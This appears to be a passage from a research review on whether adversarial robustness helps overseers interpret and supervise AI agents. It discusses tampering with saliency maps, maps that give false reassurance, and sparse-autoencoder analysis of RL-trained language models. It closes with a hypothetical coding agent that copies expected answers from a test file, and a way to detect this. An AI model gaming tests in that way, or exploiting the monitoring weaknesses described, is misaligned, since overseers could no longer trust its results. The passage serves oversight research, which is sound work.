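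*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attacks on standard networks that change an image slightly and leave the network's output almost the same, but greatly change its saliency map. Adversarial training limits how much the output can change, but doesn't directly limit changes to the map.

A simple model from Bhusal and colleagues shows how the two can come apart. If a network's output is $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function, then moving from input $x$ to $x'$ changes the gradient by at most

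$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

Robust training tends to shrink the weights $w$, which makes the map more stable. But the map can still change quickly if $H$ has a large second derivative $H''$. Bhusal and colleagues found that robust classifiers' maps were more stable under random noise, but random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen to change the map. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a robust agent's maps would withstand deliberate tampering.

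Researchers can also train directly for stable saliency maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) penalized differences between a classifier's maps for original and altered images. This made the maps more stable under attack and clearer on unaltered images.

How stable the maps look also depends on how they are displayed. When Rosynski and colleagues rescaled the gradients separately for each frame, the highlights flashed. Using one scale for the whole video made the changes smoother. If a robust agent's gradients are merely smaller, rescaling every frame to full brightness would remove any gain in stability.

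Retraining can change the maps too. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), networks that differed only in their random seed produced noticeably different maps of the same image. The maps also varied with the strength of the attack used in robust training. An overseer who has learned to read one agent's maps may have to learn to read them again after an update.

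### What the costs of robustness mean for supervision

A robust agent may earn less reward but perform more consistently, which can make unusual behavior easier to notice. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah without an attack, standard agents earned an average of 5,275 per episode, with a standard deviation of 1,586, while agents trained with the robustness penalty earned 4,320, with a standard deviation of 611. An episode with a reward of 3,000 would be 1.4 standard deviations below average for the standard agents and 2.2 for the robust ones. On Hopper, however, the standard deviations were almost equal (392 and 379), so overseers can't count on this benefit.

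Robust training can also introduce errors in ordinary conditions, as it did in Lechner and colleagues' driving networks. The overseer's experience with the standard agent then becomes a poor guide to where the robust one will fail. A person can learn to take over where the robust agent regularly fails, but only after someone discovers those failures. A saliency map may not help, because an object that the agent wrongly ignores is as dark on the map as one that doesn't matter. The overseer would have to retest the agent in the conditions where it will work, including at night and in bad weather.

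Sparse maps may also give false reassurance, because they don't show that the agent has found the right reason for its action. Lunk and colleagues trained classifiers on a simple two-dimensional problem with a region where many decision boundaries were equally accurate. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there, while adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes. Along such a stretch, the gradient depends on only one of the two inputs. The gradient correctly describes the classifier, but the classifier depends on that input because of how it was trained, not because the data favored it.

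People may still find such maps more trustworthy, as the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study did. In the medical imaging work, some robust networks' maps were noisy or highlighted artifacts such as dark regions of the scan. An overseer could guard against false reassurance by planting a known shortcut in a test version of the agent, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels, and checking whether it shows up in the maps.

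### Language-model agents

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Neither of the two closest experiments directly tested whether robustness makes a language-model agent easier to interpret. Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment used adversarial training but not reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning but did not compare robust and standard models.

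Du and colleagues followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned to solve math problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the original model and from later stages of training, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. The features that strengthened mainly represented arithmetic symbols and formatting, such as breaks between steps, while some that represented the objects and units in a problem weakened.

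Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. An overseer could conclude that most of the early improvement came from better formatting, and might change how the training graded answers. Du and colleagues reached this conclusion without making the model robust. Longer training did improve the model's reasoning, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

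The results for image classifiers may not carry over to text. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that for data other than images, the features a robust model learns may not match patterns that people can perceive, and that explanations can become less faithful. Orgad and colleagues note that many studies of language models explain only the choice of the next token, although people use these models to produce long outputs. When an agent works through a long task, as when one plays a game, an explanation of one step can miss the agent's plan and the effects of earlier mistakes.

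Another obstacle is that most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private. Atrey and colleagues' approach requires neither, because the overseer changes the situation and watches what the agent does. For example, an overseer who suspects that a coding agent is copying expected answers from a test file could change those answers and see whether the agent's program changes too.
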